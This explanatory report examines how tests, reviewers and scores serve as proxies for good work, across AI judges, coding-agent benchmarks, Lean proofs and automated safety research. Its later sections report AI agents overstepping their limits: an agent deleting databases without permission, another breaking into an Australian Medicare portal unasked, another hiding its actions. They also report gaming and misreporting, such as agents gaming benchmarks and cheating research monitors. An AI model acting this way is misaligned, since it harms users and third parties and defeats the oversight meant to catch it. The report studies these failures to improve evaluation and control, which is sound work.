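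However, Spamann and Klöhn describe their precedent as weak, so a judge who gave it little weight wasn't necessarily ignoring the law, and GPT-4o may have given it too much. The size of the sympathy effect is also uncertain, because only about eight judges saw each version of the case. The car accident experiment had twice as many judges and found no such effect. *Silicon Formalism* points out that some of the judges' apparent errors in that experiment may have been legitimate discretion, because a flexible standard encourages judges to look beyond the obvious answer.

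Experiments that directly set law against justice give better evidence that models lack something. Across about 50,000 decisions in short invented cases, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded legal rules when told to decide justly. People given the same cases balanced the two. Whether that balance is a virtue depends on what good judging is. In an abstract posted in Legal Theory Blog's *Smuha on Poetic Justice and Generative AI* (2026), Nathalie Smuha likewise argues of judicial AI in general that nobody can tell whether a tool improves judging without an ideal of judging to compare it with.

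A score based only on which side won would give full marks to a machine that reached the same result as a judge but skipped other parts of the job. Cynthia Norton, a bankruptcy judge in Missouri, says she would "hold my nose" and follow binding law even if it meant creating a bad precedent. But she would probably give her ruling orally instead of publishing an opinion, or add a footnote explaining that she disliked the result. She might also urge the higher court to reconsider its approach. She often warns lawyers beforehand that they may regret not settling.

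### When the law has no settled answer

The researchers chose a car accident case that had an expected answer. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (2026), Eric Alston and William Lehr list three kinds of case that are harder to settle by computation. The first is new cases, where social or technological change has produced facts that the law was not designed for. In the second, the facts are clear but the legal standard is too imprecise to decide the case. The third requires a judge to weigh values that have no common scale.

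One insurance dispute was partly about whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under the policy. A federal appeals judge asked an AI model and found the answer helpful, although the court decided the case on other grounds, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. Daniel Ho of Stanford objects in The Verge's *All rise for JudgeGPT* (2026) that a chatbot is not a "lookup engine for American English", because its answers depend on how its developer trained and tuned it.

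Pruss and Allen argue in *Against AI Jurisprudence* that using a model doesn't remove the judge's own choices either. Someone has to pick the model and word the question. The legal scholar Jonathan Choi put five legal questions to ChatGPT, each in 2,000 different wordings, and the answers changed with the wording. Rizner, in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, calls the choice of model an exercise of legal judgment. His example is an old dispute over whether a contract is a promise people should keep or an option to pay damages instead.

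### An AI arbitrator

In arbitration, people agree to let a private decision-maker settle their dispute instead of a court. The American Arbitration Association, which administers such cases, introduced an AI arbitrator in November 2025. At first it handled only two-party construction disputes that could be argued entirely on documents. Both parties have to agree to use it.

The system Feiner describes in The Verge runs on OpenAI's models. It takes the parties through their dispute and checks with each side that it has understood the facts. It then drafts a decision on who should win and why. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it where necessary and issues the final award.

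These limits deal with some of the difficulties. No witness gives evidence in person, so the system can read nearly everything a human arbitrator would use. The parties' consent also makes it easier to justify an unusual procedure. But the association developed the system using past construction awards, and agreement with past arbitrators is only a proxy for deciding correctly.

Human review protects the parties only if the reviewers are willing to reject a draft. Bail judges became more lenient in borderline cases when software recommended leniency, and an arbitrator who receives a complete, well-written decision may also find it easier to agree. The association could check whether drafts have this effect by having some arbitrators decide a sample of cases before seeing the draft.

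### Reasons, hearings and appeals

Someone who loses a case arguably deserves a hearing and an explanation even if neither would have changed the result. A hearing lets them correct mistakes and answer the other side. An explanation shows them that the court considered their argument, gives a higher court something to check, and commits the court to treating similar cases the same way.

Norton warns that a judge who consults AI may pick up information from outside the case, which the parties have no opportunity to rebut. A model's stated reasons are also a problem, because it can write a convincing opinion for almost any result. Some proponents would compare AI and human opinions by how persuasive expert readers find them, but *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) argues that an opinion's legitimacy comes from principled reasoning, not persuasive wording. Training a model to persuade would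 also run into Goodhart's law, because the model could score well with good prose that hides a bad argument.

In a 2026 lecture, Posner said that an AI's stated reasons may not be what led to its decision. That is a fair criticism, but it also seems to apply to the judges in the war crimes experiment, whose opinions left out what had apparently moved them. Posner also argued on grounds of responsibility that when a case could go either way, a human should "flip the coin" so that people can argue about it.

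Supporters of AI judges reply that real courts often fail to provide the hearing and reasons they promise. As chief justice of Michigan, Bridget McCormack, who now leads the arbitration association, reviewed complaints that judges had ignored key evidence or failed to rule on an issue. A system that checks its understanding with both sides and covers every issue might serve the parties better than an overworked judge, and it might also be faster. Lat writes in *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)* that he would gladly have accepted an immediate ruling from a "judge-bot" on a traffic ticket instead of waiting months for a trial. He suggests that courts try AI judges in minor cases where everyone consents.

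This reply is strong for small disputes but weaker for serious ones. *Accuracy and the Robot Judge* (Hasday, 2025) considers how the case for robot judges would change if someone showed they were more accurate than human ones. Showing this would require an agreed measure of accuracy, which the law lacks. Consistency is also less valuable if, as Choi found, a change of wording can change the answer, because a party with a skilled lawyer could exploit that.

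Being able to appeal helps only people with the time and money to do it. In US arbitration it offers little protection even to them, because courts can normally overturn an award only on narrow grounds, such as corruption or an arbitrator exceeding their powers. An ordinary mistake about the law is usually not enough. If the AI arbitrator makes an error and the human reviewer misses it, the error is therefore especially hard to correct.

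### The EU's rule for courts

The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it is meant to help a court research or interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. The same applies to similar uses in arbitration and other dispute resolution. This category excludes purely administrative tasks, such as removing names from judgments. The Act's preamble says that AI may support judges but that a human must make the final decision.

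The duties for such systems include human oversight, record-keeping and an appropriate level of accuracy. They were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment in force since July postponed them to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). From then on, a company that sells such a system to courts will have to state how accurate the system is and which measure it used.

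## Software changes written by AI agents

Programmers can often tell within minutes whether a change to a program works. They write tests, which are small programs that run parts of the software and check the results. AI companies use such tests to measure and train coding agents, which are AI systems that edit software on their own. The tests serve as the verifier, meaning the program, model or person that checks an output and returns a score.

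OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, works. Each task comes from a real problem that someone reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects and a developer later fixed. The agent gets a description of the problem and the project's code from before the fix, then edits the code. A program runs two sets of tests that the agent couldn't see while editing. The first set fails on the old code and should pass if the problem is fixed. The second set passes on the old code and should still pass if the agent hasn't broken anything those tests cover. The agent gets credit only if every test passes.

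In 2024 OpenAI had engineers check 1,699 of these tasks and kept 500 that seemed fair, under the name SWE-bench Verified. Passing the tests is still only a proxy for producing a change that the project's maintainers, the developers who decide what goes into the software, would be willing to adopt.

### Would the maintainers accept it?

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recruited four maintainers from three projects, which supply 95 of the 500 tasks. They reviewed 296 changes by five AI models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these changes, 265 had passed the tests. For each of the 296 changes, the maintainers said whether they would merge it into the project's main code or ask for corrections first.

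Maintainers can be fussy or inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before, without telling them which changes came from humans and which from AI. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes. METR therefore divides the agents' merge rates by 0.68, so a merge rate of 34% becomes an adjusted rate of 50%.

The merge rate averaged 34.9 percentage points below the test score before this adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterwards. Together, the two gaps imply roughly the following averages.

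| | Passed the tests | Maintainers would merge | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adjustment | 58% | 23% | 35 points |
| After adjustment | 58% | 33% | 24 points |

So maintainers would reject about 60% of the changes that passed the tests, or a little over 40% after the adjustment. METR describes the adjusted figure as roughly half.

The adjustment is rough, but its uncertainties seem unlikely to remove the gap. With only 47 human changes, the 68% could easily be off by 13 points either way, which would put the adjusted gap anywhere from about 16 to 30 points. The adjustment also assumes that maintainers never accept a bad change by mistake. If they sometimes do, the adjusted rate overstates how many of the agents' changes are good. But METR acknowledges that the maintainers may have recognised some of the human changes, which would make the baseline too high and the agents look worse than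 they are.

METR sorted the rejections by their main reason. Some changes were poor code, for example because they were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Others fixed the problem but broke something else, and some didn't fix the problem at all. The tests were supposed to catch the last two kinds of failure. Poor code can work correctly and still make the software harder to maintain, which the tests don't measure.

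The mix of reasons for rejection changed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did much better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more changes that passed the tests without solving the problem. With Claude Opus 4, the merge rate barely rose, but many changes that would previously have failed the tests now failed only on code quality. GPT-5 wrote noticeably worse code than the Anthropic models.

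Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually revises a change after a maintainer comments on it, so METR does not conclude that agents are incapable of writing acceptable changes. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the complaints about style. The maintainers reviewed old problems without their usual automatic checks. METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents. Merge rates seemed to improve 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the evidence for this is weak. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference was 4.1 points and no longer statistically significant.

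A smaller METR comparison from 2025 had an even worse result for the agent. It used one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 18 tasks. METR's own staff reviewed four changes that had passed the tests and found none of them ready to merge. But the tasks were much bigger, with human solutions averaging more than 500 lines of code, compared with about 17 in the 2026 study.

### Evidence from 2026

*Are LLMs not getting better?*, a post on the blog Entropic Thoughts, expresses METR's result in terms of task length. Models succeed half the time on tasks about 50 minutes long if the code only has to pass the tests, but on tasks only 8 minutes long if a maintainer has to approve the change. In a forum discussion of the post, one reader objects that the models METR tested predate a noticeable jump in quality with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

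Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026) describes a later benchmark, which Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, published in June 2026. Experienced maintainers wrote the criteria, which are meant to capture whether they would merge a change. The best model on the hardest tasks, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4%. These tasks are hard by design, so the score doesn't mean that models have got worse since METR's study. It also doesn't show how many of the rejected changes would have passed ordinary tests, so it doesn't establish whether the gap has narrowed.

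*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined what happened in real projects to changes meant to make software faster. Projects merged 41% of the changes by agents and 80% of those by humans. The difference in quality is probably smaller than these rates suggest. Projects merged about 95% of the changes that a reviewer had approved, whether the author was an agent or a human. Among changes that nobody had approved, they merged 61% of those by humans and 12% of those by agents, perhaps because many human authors could merge their own work.

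Even a merged change isn't necessarily a good one. The same researchers measured 30 of the agents' merged changes and found that 18 clearly improved speed, while 9 made no significant difference or made the software slower. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged changes by agents and found that the odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times those of human changes in the same projects. If 10% of human changes needed a fix, for example, about 15% of the agents' would. Agents made most of the fixes to agents' changes. The changes that later needed fixing looked nearly the same as the rest when they were merged, so a more careful reviewer might not have spotted them. A maintainer's approval is a better target than a test score, but it is still a proxy for software that works well over time.

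### Good changes that fail the tests

Tests can also fail a change that a maintainer would accept. In its 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious faults in the tests or the task description for 59.4% of the tasks.

The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required one particular way of writing the solution. In one task, the tests checked for a function named `get_annotation`, a name the human developer had chosen but the task description never mentioned. An agent that solved the problem using a different function name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for something the agent hadn't been asked to do. In one of these tasks, the human developer had fixed three problems at once, and the benchmark described only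 one of them but tested for all three.

OpenAI chose these tasks because a strong model had trouble with them, so they are not typical. They still make up about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%. If none of those were solvable, a model could not honestly score above about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

Some of those scores were probably inflated. The tasks and their solutions are public, and every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce details of some of them from its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of these tasks, the tests required a setting called `edit_only` that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned that a later version of the software had introduced it.

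METR's study, unlike OpenAI's, seems to suggest that tests rarely reject good work. Its maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests on 27 tasks, and found only one task where the tests had rejected a change worth merging. But the sample was small, and METR did not focus on the most troublesome tasks. The standards also differed, since OpenAI asked whether a solution worked, while METR's maintainers could reject a working solution because it was badly written.

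OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Many tests were again too strict, but the engineers judged that in 9.4% of tasks the main fault was tests that checked so little that an incomplete solution could pass.

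The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, only 70% are sound, so at least 10 points of the 80.3% must come from broken tasks. Models may have passed some of these because the tests were weak, and others by guessing or remembering what the tests required.

A test score can therefore be wrong in two directions, and the errors partly cancel. Let $T$ mean that a change passes the tests and $M$ that it is good enough to merge. Then

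$$P(T)-P(M)=P(T\text{ and not }M)-P(M\text{ and not }T)$$

Suppose 60 of 100 changes pass the tests but only 50 are good. The tests might have passed 10 bad changes and failed no good ones, or passed 25 bad changes and failed 15 good ones. The score is 10 points too high in both cases, but the tests give 10 wrong results in the first and 40 in the second. The number of wrong results matters to anyone deciding whether to accept a particular change. It also matters to a company that trains a model on the tests, because each wrong result rewards bad work or penalises good work, and the model may learn to exploit the weak tests.

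### What an agent does outside the repository

So far, the errors have all concerned the code that the agent handed in. But agents can often also run commands, browse the web and use other people's systems. A lending model can only affect whether the lender makes a loan and on what terms. An agent chooses its own steps, and nobody can list in advance everything those steps might affect. If $V(a)$ is the value of the finished task when the agent takes actions $a$, and $h_j(a)$ is the harm to some other system or person $j$, the full payoff is

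$$\pi(a)=V(a)-\sum_j h_j(a)$$

A test measures $V$ at best. Each $h_j$ is a payoff the test omits, and the number of omitted payoffs grows with the number of systems an agent can reach.

The Australian government's cyber security agency (ASD, 2026) describes a minor case from August 2026 in which someone asked an AI assistant to book gym classes. The assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. It did what its user had asked, but could not undo the harm to the other customer.

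Coding agents can cause more serious losses. Several developers reported in July that GPT-5.6 had deleted files and whole databases without permission, according to the OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026). METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent exceeded its task and took steps to hide what it was doing. A list of known incidents can't show how common such behaviour is, but it shows that agents don't always leave an accurate record to check.

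### The Medicare data portal

The best-documented example involves research rather than programming. In June 2026, OpenAI staff had an agent research public spending on medicines in Australia. The *Terms of Reference* from the prime minister's department (PM&C) for a government review state that the agent was running on a model OpenAI had not released.

According to documents tabled in the Australian parliament and reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute on 19 June. It then broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed personal information or deleted anything.

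Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, compared the agent's break-in, which nobody had requested, to climbing a fence that wasn't very high. "It wasn't asked to. That's our concern here," he said in AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). But someone who graded only the agent's report on medicine spending would have had no reason to mark it down, and the extra data might even have improved the grade.

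The harm also took a long time to become known. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, in an email to an address for security tips from the public. Officials didn't see the email until the next day, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Any score OpenAI calculated when the agent finished its work would have come too early to include the consequences.

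By then, other people had borne most of the consequences. The government closed the portal, which researchers had used regularly, and moved the data to more secure systems. OpenAI apologised and set up an Australian task force, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review. The recommendations include considering deadlines for reporting such incidents, but they don't yet create a duty to report, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

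### Tests, reviewers and limits on access

Better tests would fix some of these problems. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write benchmark tasks from scratch, because the tests in open-source projects were written to check one particular solution. Projects that use agents also need to review the tests the agents write. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, 2026) examined 86,156 changes to test files by five coding agents and found that 80.2% contained only weak checks of the result or no explicit check. The number of tests an agent adds is therefore a poor measure of its work.

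Human developers may not do much better. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) found that the tests agents add resemble those of developers in the same project. Agents differed more clearly in how seldom they updated or deleted old tests. A project can ask agents to maintain old tests, and it can run each new test on the old code. In *Merged, Not Measured*, the tests that came with 17 of 28 merged changes also passed on the code before the change. Such tests may be useful for confirming that the program still gives the right answers, but they can't show that it has become faster.

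A maintainer reviewing a change can notice problems that nobody wrote a test for, but review is slower and less consistent than testing. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had once accepted. More importantly, a reviewer normally sees only the finished work. Someone could check every figure in a report on medicine spending without learning that the agent had broken into a website to get them.

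Limits on access work differently because they don't depend on anyone judging the result. If $s(a)$ is the score and $A$ is the set of actions open to the agent, the agent can do no better than

$$\max_{a\in A}\; s(a)$$

Removing an action from $A$ prevents the harm it could do, even if nobody has measured that harm or added it to the score. An agent that can't write to a company's live database can't delete it, even if doing so would help with the task. ASD recommends that individuals use agents only for low-risk tasks, avoid giving them broad access, and have a person approve what they do.

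Limits can prevent useful work, since an agent with no internet access can't research medicine spending. They are also hard to set well. A list of approved websites might easily have included the Medicare portal, a sensible place to look for public statistics. The limit would have had to cover what the agent did on the site, and somebody would have had to enforce it. In *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026), the security researcher Ax Sharma argues that organisations need to monitor agents while they are running, since even OpenAI did not notice this breach at the time.

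Strict limits on a programming agent are often easy to set. A developer can give the agent a disposable copy of the repository, with no passwords and no connection to other systems, and take back only the edited files. The agent then has little opportunity to cause harm outside the code that the tests and the reviewer check, although those checks can still be wrong about the code.

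## Mathematical proofs and AI safety research by AI agents

A software test runs a program on a few chosen inputs, so a faulty program can still pass. A mathematical proof covers every case, and a computer can check it step by step. Many mathematicians use a program called Lean for this. A person or an AI agent writes the theorem and its proof as code, and Lean's core, called the kernel, accepts the proof only if each step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. An accepted proof is the cleanest target in any of the cases so far, because the verdict doesn't depend on anyone's opinion and checking a theorem doesn't change whether it is true.

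In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by an AI model. About 45% came with Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena Project's blog about using Lean. OpenAI withdrew three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. That is consistent with Lean catching such mistakes, but it doesn't show how many errors remain in the other papers without Lean code.

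### What Lean checks

Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement in the code, which may not be the statement the writer had in mind. Xena Project gives this attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem as an example:

$$\text{for all } a,b,c,n\in\mathbb{N} \text{ with } n\ge 3,\quad a^n+b^n\neq c^n$$

In Lean the natural numbers $\mathbb{N}$ include 0, and $0^3+0^3=0^3$, so the statement is false. Lean will accept it as well-formed but will never accept a proof of it. The opposite mistake, writing a statement that is trivially true, is more dangerous. If the writer had accidentally required $n$ to be both above 3 and below 3, no number would meet the condition, and Lean would accept a very short proof that establishes nothing about the intended theorem.

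An expert can spot such a slip in two lines of code, but some statements are far longer. The company Axiom used AI to produce a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and according to Xena Project, nobody is known to have carefully checked the most intricate ones. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works, since a wrong definition would probably leave a group off the list and make the theorem false. That is good evidence, but the proof would still work if a definition were too broad and let extra groups onto the list.

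The Lean code may also prove less than the paper. Xena Project counts 290 OpenAI theorems with code (about 40% of the papers), and in about 38 of them the code doesn't state the main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code covered everything, but counting papers "with Lean code" would still overestimate how many main results Lean had checked.

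*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) describes a different mismatch. OpenAI published a written proof and a Lean proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can blow up. Bastounis and colleagues found that the two proofs don't correspond. If the Lean statement is right, the theorem is still true, but a mathematician who reads the written proof to learn why is following an argument that Lean never checked.

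Lean can have bugs, and a strong enough search may find them. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that Lean accepted the false proof because its kernel skipped a check. A week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, also accepted it because of an unrelated bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving the bug report. De Moura concludes that a second checker is still worth using, because getting a false proof past both took two separate bugs. This seems right, but an AI company that rewards a model whenever Lean accepts a proof also, in effect, rewards it for finding bugs in Lean.

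These problems are small compared with those of software tests or hiring scores, and most have known fixes. Someone can read the statement, compile the code, check for added axioms and run a second checker. By mid-November nobody had done all of this systematically for OpenAI's papers, although Xena Project had no reason to think any would fail.

### Solving problems and understanding them

Lean also can't measure whether a theorem was worth proving. In September 2026, twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration that Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

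Their argument is a case of Goodhart's law. When only people could solve famous problems, a solution was a reliable sign that someone had found new ideas. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified those ideas, ideally until students could learn them from a textbook. An AI company that treats famous problems as a benchmark can produce solutions without the rest of this process. The medallists also worry about other benefits that the benchmark leaves out. Supervisors assign problems partly to develop students' skills, and rushed papers may not credit the earlier work they build on.

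In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics is understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding has changed before. Mathematicians came to accept symbolic calculation, computer-assisted proofs, and arguments so long that no one person can fully absorb them. Mathematicians may have to work out as a group what an AI proof means, as they already do for difficult human proofs. Xena Project's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026) is also enthusiastic, though it reports that many mathematicians are upset.

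A proof is useful even before anyone understands it. It stops people from spending years trying to prove a false statement, and it gives them an argument to study. The medallists would probably accept this, since they write that AI could speed up genuine understanding. The dispute is about whether anyone will study the argument. A company whose target is the number of solved problems has little reason to pay for that work, and mathematicians may not keep up with hundreds of papers at once.

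The number of checked theorems would be no better a target. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues are Lean experts who welcome AI's help, but in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) they warn that a badly run rush to translate all of mathematics into Lean would probably do lasting damage.

### Agents working on measurable safety failures

AI safety research, which tries to prevent harm from AI systems, has no equivalent of Lean, but some failures are common and well defined enough that researchers have built benchmarks for them. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave ten such failures to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had to find ways to train small open models to behave better.

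For each failure the procedure was as follows:

1. Four agents surveyed earlier research and wrote a shared summary.
2. Five other agents worked in parallel. Each proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, read the code. It rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.
4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the result.
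5. The agents saw one another's scores and code and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

The score combined three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score the method had closed. They then took the geometric mean of these fractions,

$$\left(c_1 c_2\cdots c_k\right)^{1/k}$$

which is zero if any of them is zero. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third therefore scores 0, while one that closes half of it on all three scores 0.5. This makes it harder to succeed by exploiting one benchmark. The evaluation program also disqualified any method that clearly reduced the model's general knowledge, mathematical ability or ability to follow instructions.

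| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the goal | 96% |
| Deception | States what it privately knows to be false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in its data | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with disguised harmful requests | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets someone's demographic group drive its answer | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information | 57% |
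| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's false belief | 26% |

These figures come from benchmarks that the agents were trying to improve, so they could overstate the real change. Chen and colleagues therefore kept one benchmark per failure hidden from the agents. The top method beat the untrained model on all ten of these. They also ran Petri, a tool that puts a model through simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. Petri was the fairest test because they hadn't used it to choose between methods. The chosen methods did better than the original model on almost every failure, and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents optimised only one benchmark,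 the improvement did not carry over.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* compares the agents with people, using 30 ideas collected from 28 safety researchers who had up to eight hours each. The ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method outperformed them on all seven. On deception, the paper reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers closed 20%.

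The comparison favours the agents because, as Chen and colleagues point out, the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so it is partly luck. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores had random errors of about 3 points, the best would look about 8 points better than it was. That is far too little to explain a 65-point lead, but the agents' ability to revise may well explain much of it. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero, which is a likely result for first attempts under such a strict rule.

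Some agents also cheated. They resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a higher score by chance, built training data to imitate the benchmark, or hid a step that broke the rules. Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 runs and excluded the 2.4% in which they detected cheating. The held-out benchmark and Petri give some protection against cheating they missed.

The paper justifies delegating this work by saying that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides what succeeds. This slightly overstates the case, because a language model grades some of the benchmarks and people chose all of them. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, a forum post by Frmsaul (2026), describes the division of labour more clearly. Agents can take over tasks with a number to improve, but people still have to decide which numbers matter. Some questions are also hard to turn into a number, such as whether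 a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

### Choosing between research proposals

Choosing what to study is one part of safety research that has no measurable target. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models prefer the same safety research proposals as experienced researchers. Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart.

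The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researcher's preferred proposal 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would do so 77% of the time. The 60% may be mostly luck. The study tested 19 models on 92 pairs. If they had all guessed, each would typically have scored within about 5 points of 50%, and the best would be expected to score about 60%. Fable 5's rise from 48% to 60% when it was allowed to reason for longer is some evidence of real ability. But every other model scored within the range that guessing could produce, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best on general tests of AI agents.

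Part of the gap comes from how the models interpret the task. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies about 23% on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. The models tended to prefer whichever proposal answered the question more directly, despite instructions not to focus on that. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points. A company could probably fix this tendency without improving a model's ability to judge research.

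### Are experts' preferences a sound target?

Before the discussions, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, about what chance would give. Discussion and keeping only high-confidence judgments raised agreement to 68%, and keeping only large differences in score raised it further. The 77% therefore applies to unusually clear cases. A research manager often has to choose between proposals that seem about equally good, and the labels would offer little guidance there.

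In 17% of disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, which discussion can fix. More careful reading won't settle the 23% that came from different expectations about what would work, or the 21% that came from weighting importance, tractability and novelty differently. The researchers scored 15 proposals in 90 minutes, or six minutes per proposal, before an hour of discussion. A reader of *TASTE* objected on the forum LessWrong that this was too little time to form a considered opinion.

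If the disagreement is random error, even a perfect judge couldn't match every label. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each researcher independently picks it with probability $a$. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$a^2+(1-a)^2=0.77$$

which gives $a\approx 0.87$. A perfect judge would then match the labels 87% of the time, and a model that matches them 60% of the time would be picking the better proposal about 64% of the time. If researchers share the same blind spots, however, they will agree more often than their accuracy justifies, and a model could lose points for being right.

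The larger problem is that nobody carried out the research. The target is whether one researcher liked the sound of a project, which may differ from the construct, whether the project would have been worth doing. As with court rulings, no later event in the data shows which choice was correct. The labels are useful for testing whether a model can predict researchers' opinions, which could save researchers some time. They would be risky as a training target, because when Baig and colleagues showed models example judgments, the models often used shortcuts such as checking which techniques a particular researcher liked.

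Other benchmarks use different proxies. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses peer reviewers' scores for 1,099 machine learning proposals reconstructed from conference submissions. These scores provide many more labels, but they are still opinions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares models' proposals with what researchers in the same field went on to publish. This comparison depends less on any one person's taste, but a good idea that nobody else had would score lower.

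### Is there a gap between checkable and open-ended tasks?

The contrast between OpenAI's 722 papers and the scores on TASTE suggests that AI is much better at tasks whose results can be checked than at open-ended ones. "Verifier's law", the idea that AI improves fastest at tasks that are easy to check, would predict this gap.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) provides the best evidence against a wide gap. In this test, a model designs a series of experiments on an open-ended problem in AI development, while a separate agent writes all the code. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing time as the best human expert to reach the same result, at about a thirtieth of the cost. By this measure, models' advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025. However, progress measured by final score has not sped up. The problems were also given in advance and had a score,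 so *TasteVal* shows that models can exercise judgment in pursuing a measurable goal, but it doesn't show that they can choose the goal.

Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found the same boundary in political science, where the newest models designed better studies than those a leading scholar had published but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* found the opposite pattern, with models matching researchers' broad directions but falling far behind on concrete approaches. That gap may reflect the target more than the models' ability, because a sound approach gets no credit if nobody published it.

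So the gap may lie more between pursuing a question and choosing one than between proofs and everything else. It is harder to tell whether the gap is growing, because the tests of open-ended work are so imprecise. Under the assumptions above, a model that went from picking the better proposal 64% of the time to 74% would gain only about 7 points on TASTE, less than the test's margin of error of about 10.

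## What models learn when trained on a scored outcome

In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a program scores a model's answers, for example by running a software test or comparing them with a known answer. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) contrasts this with preference tuning, where the scores come from a model that has learned what people like.

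One common version, known as GRPO, works like this:

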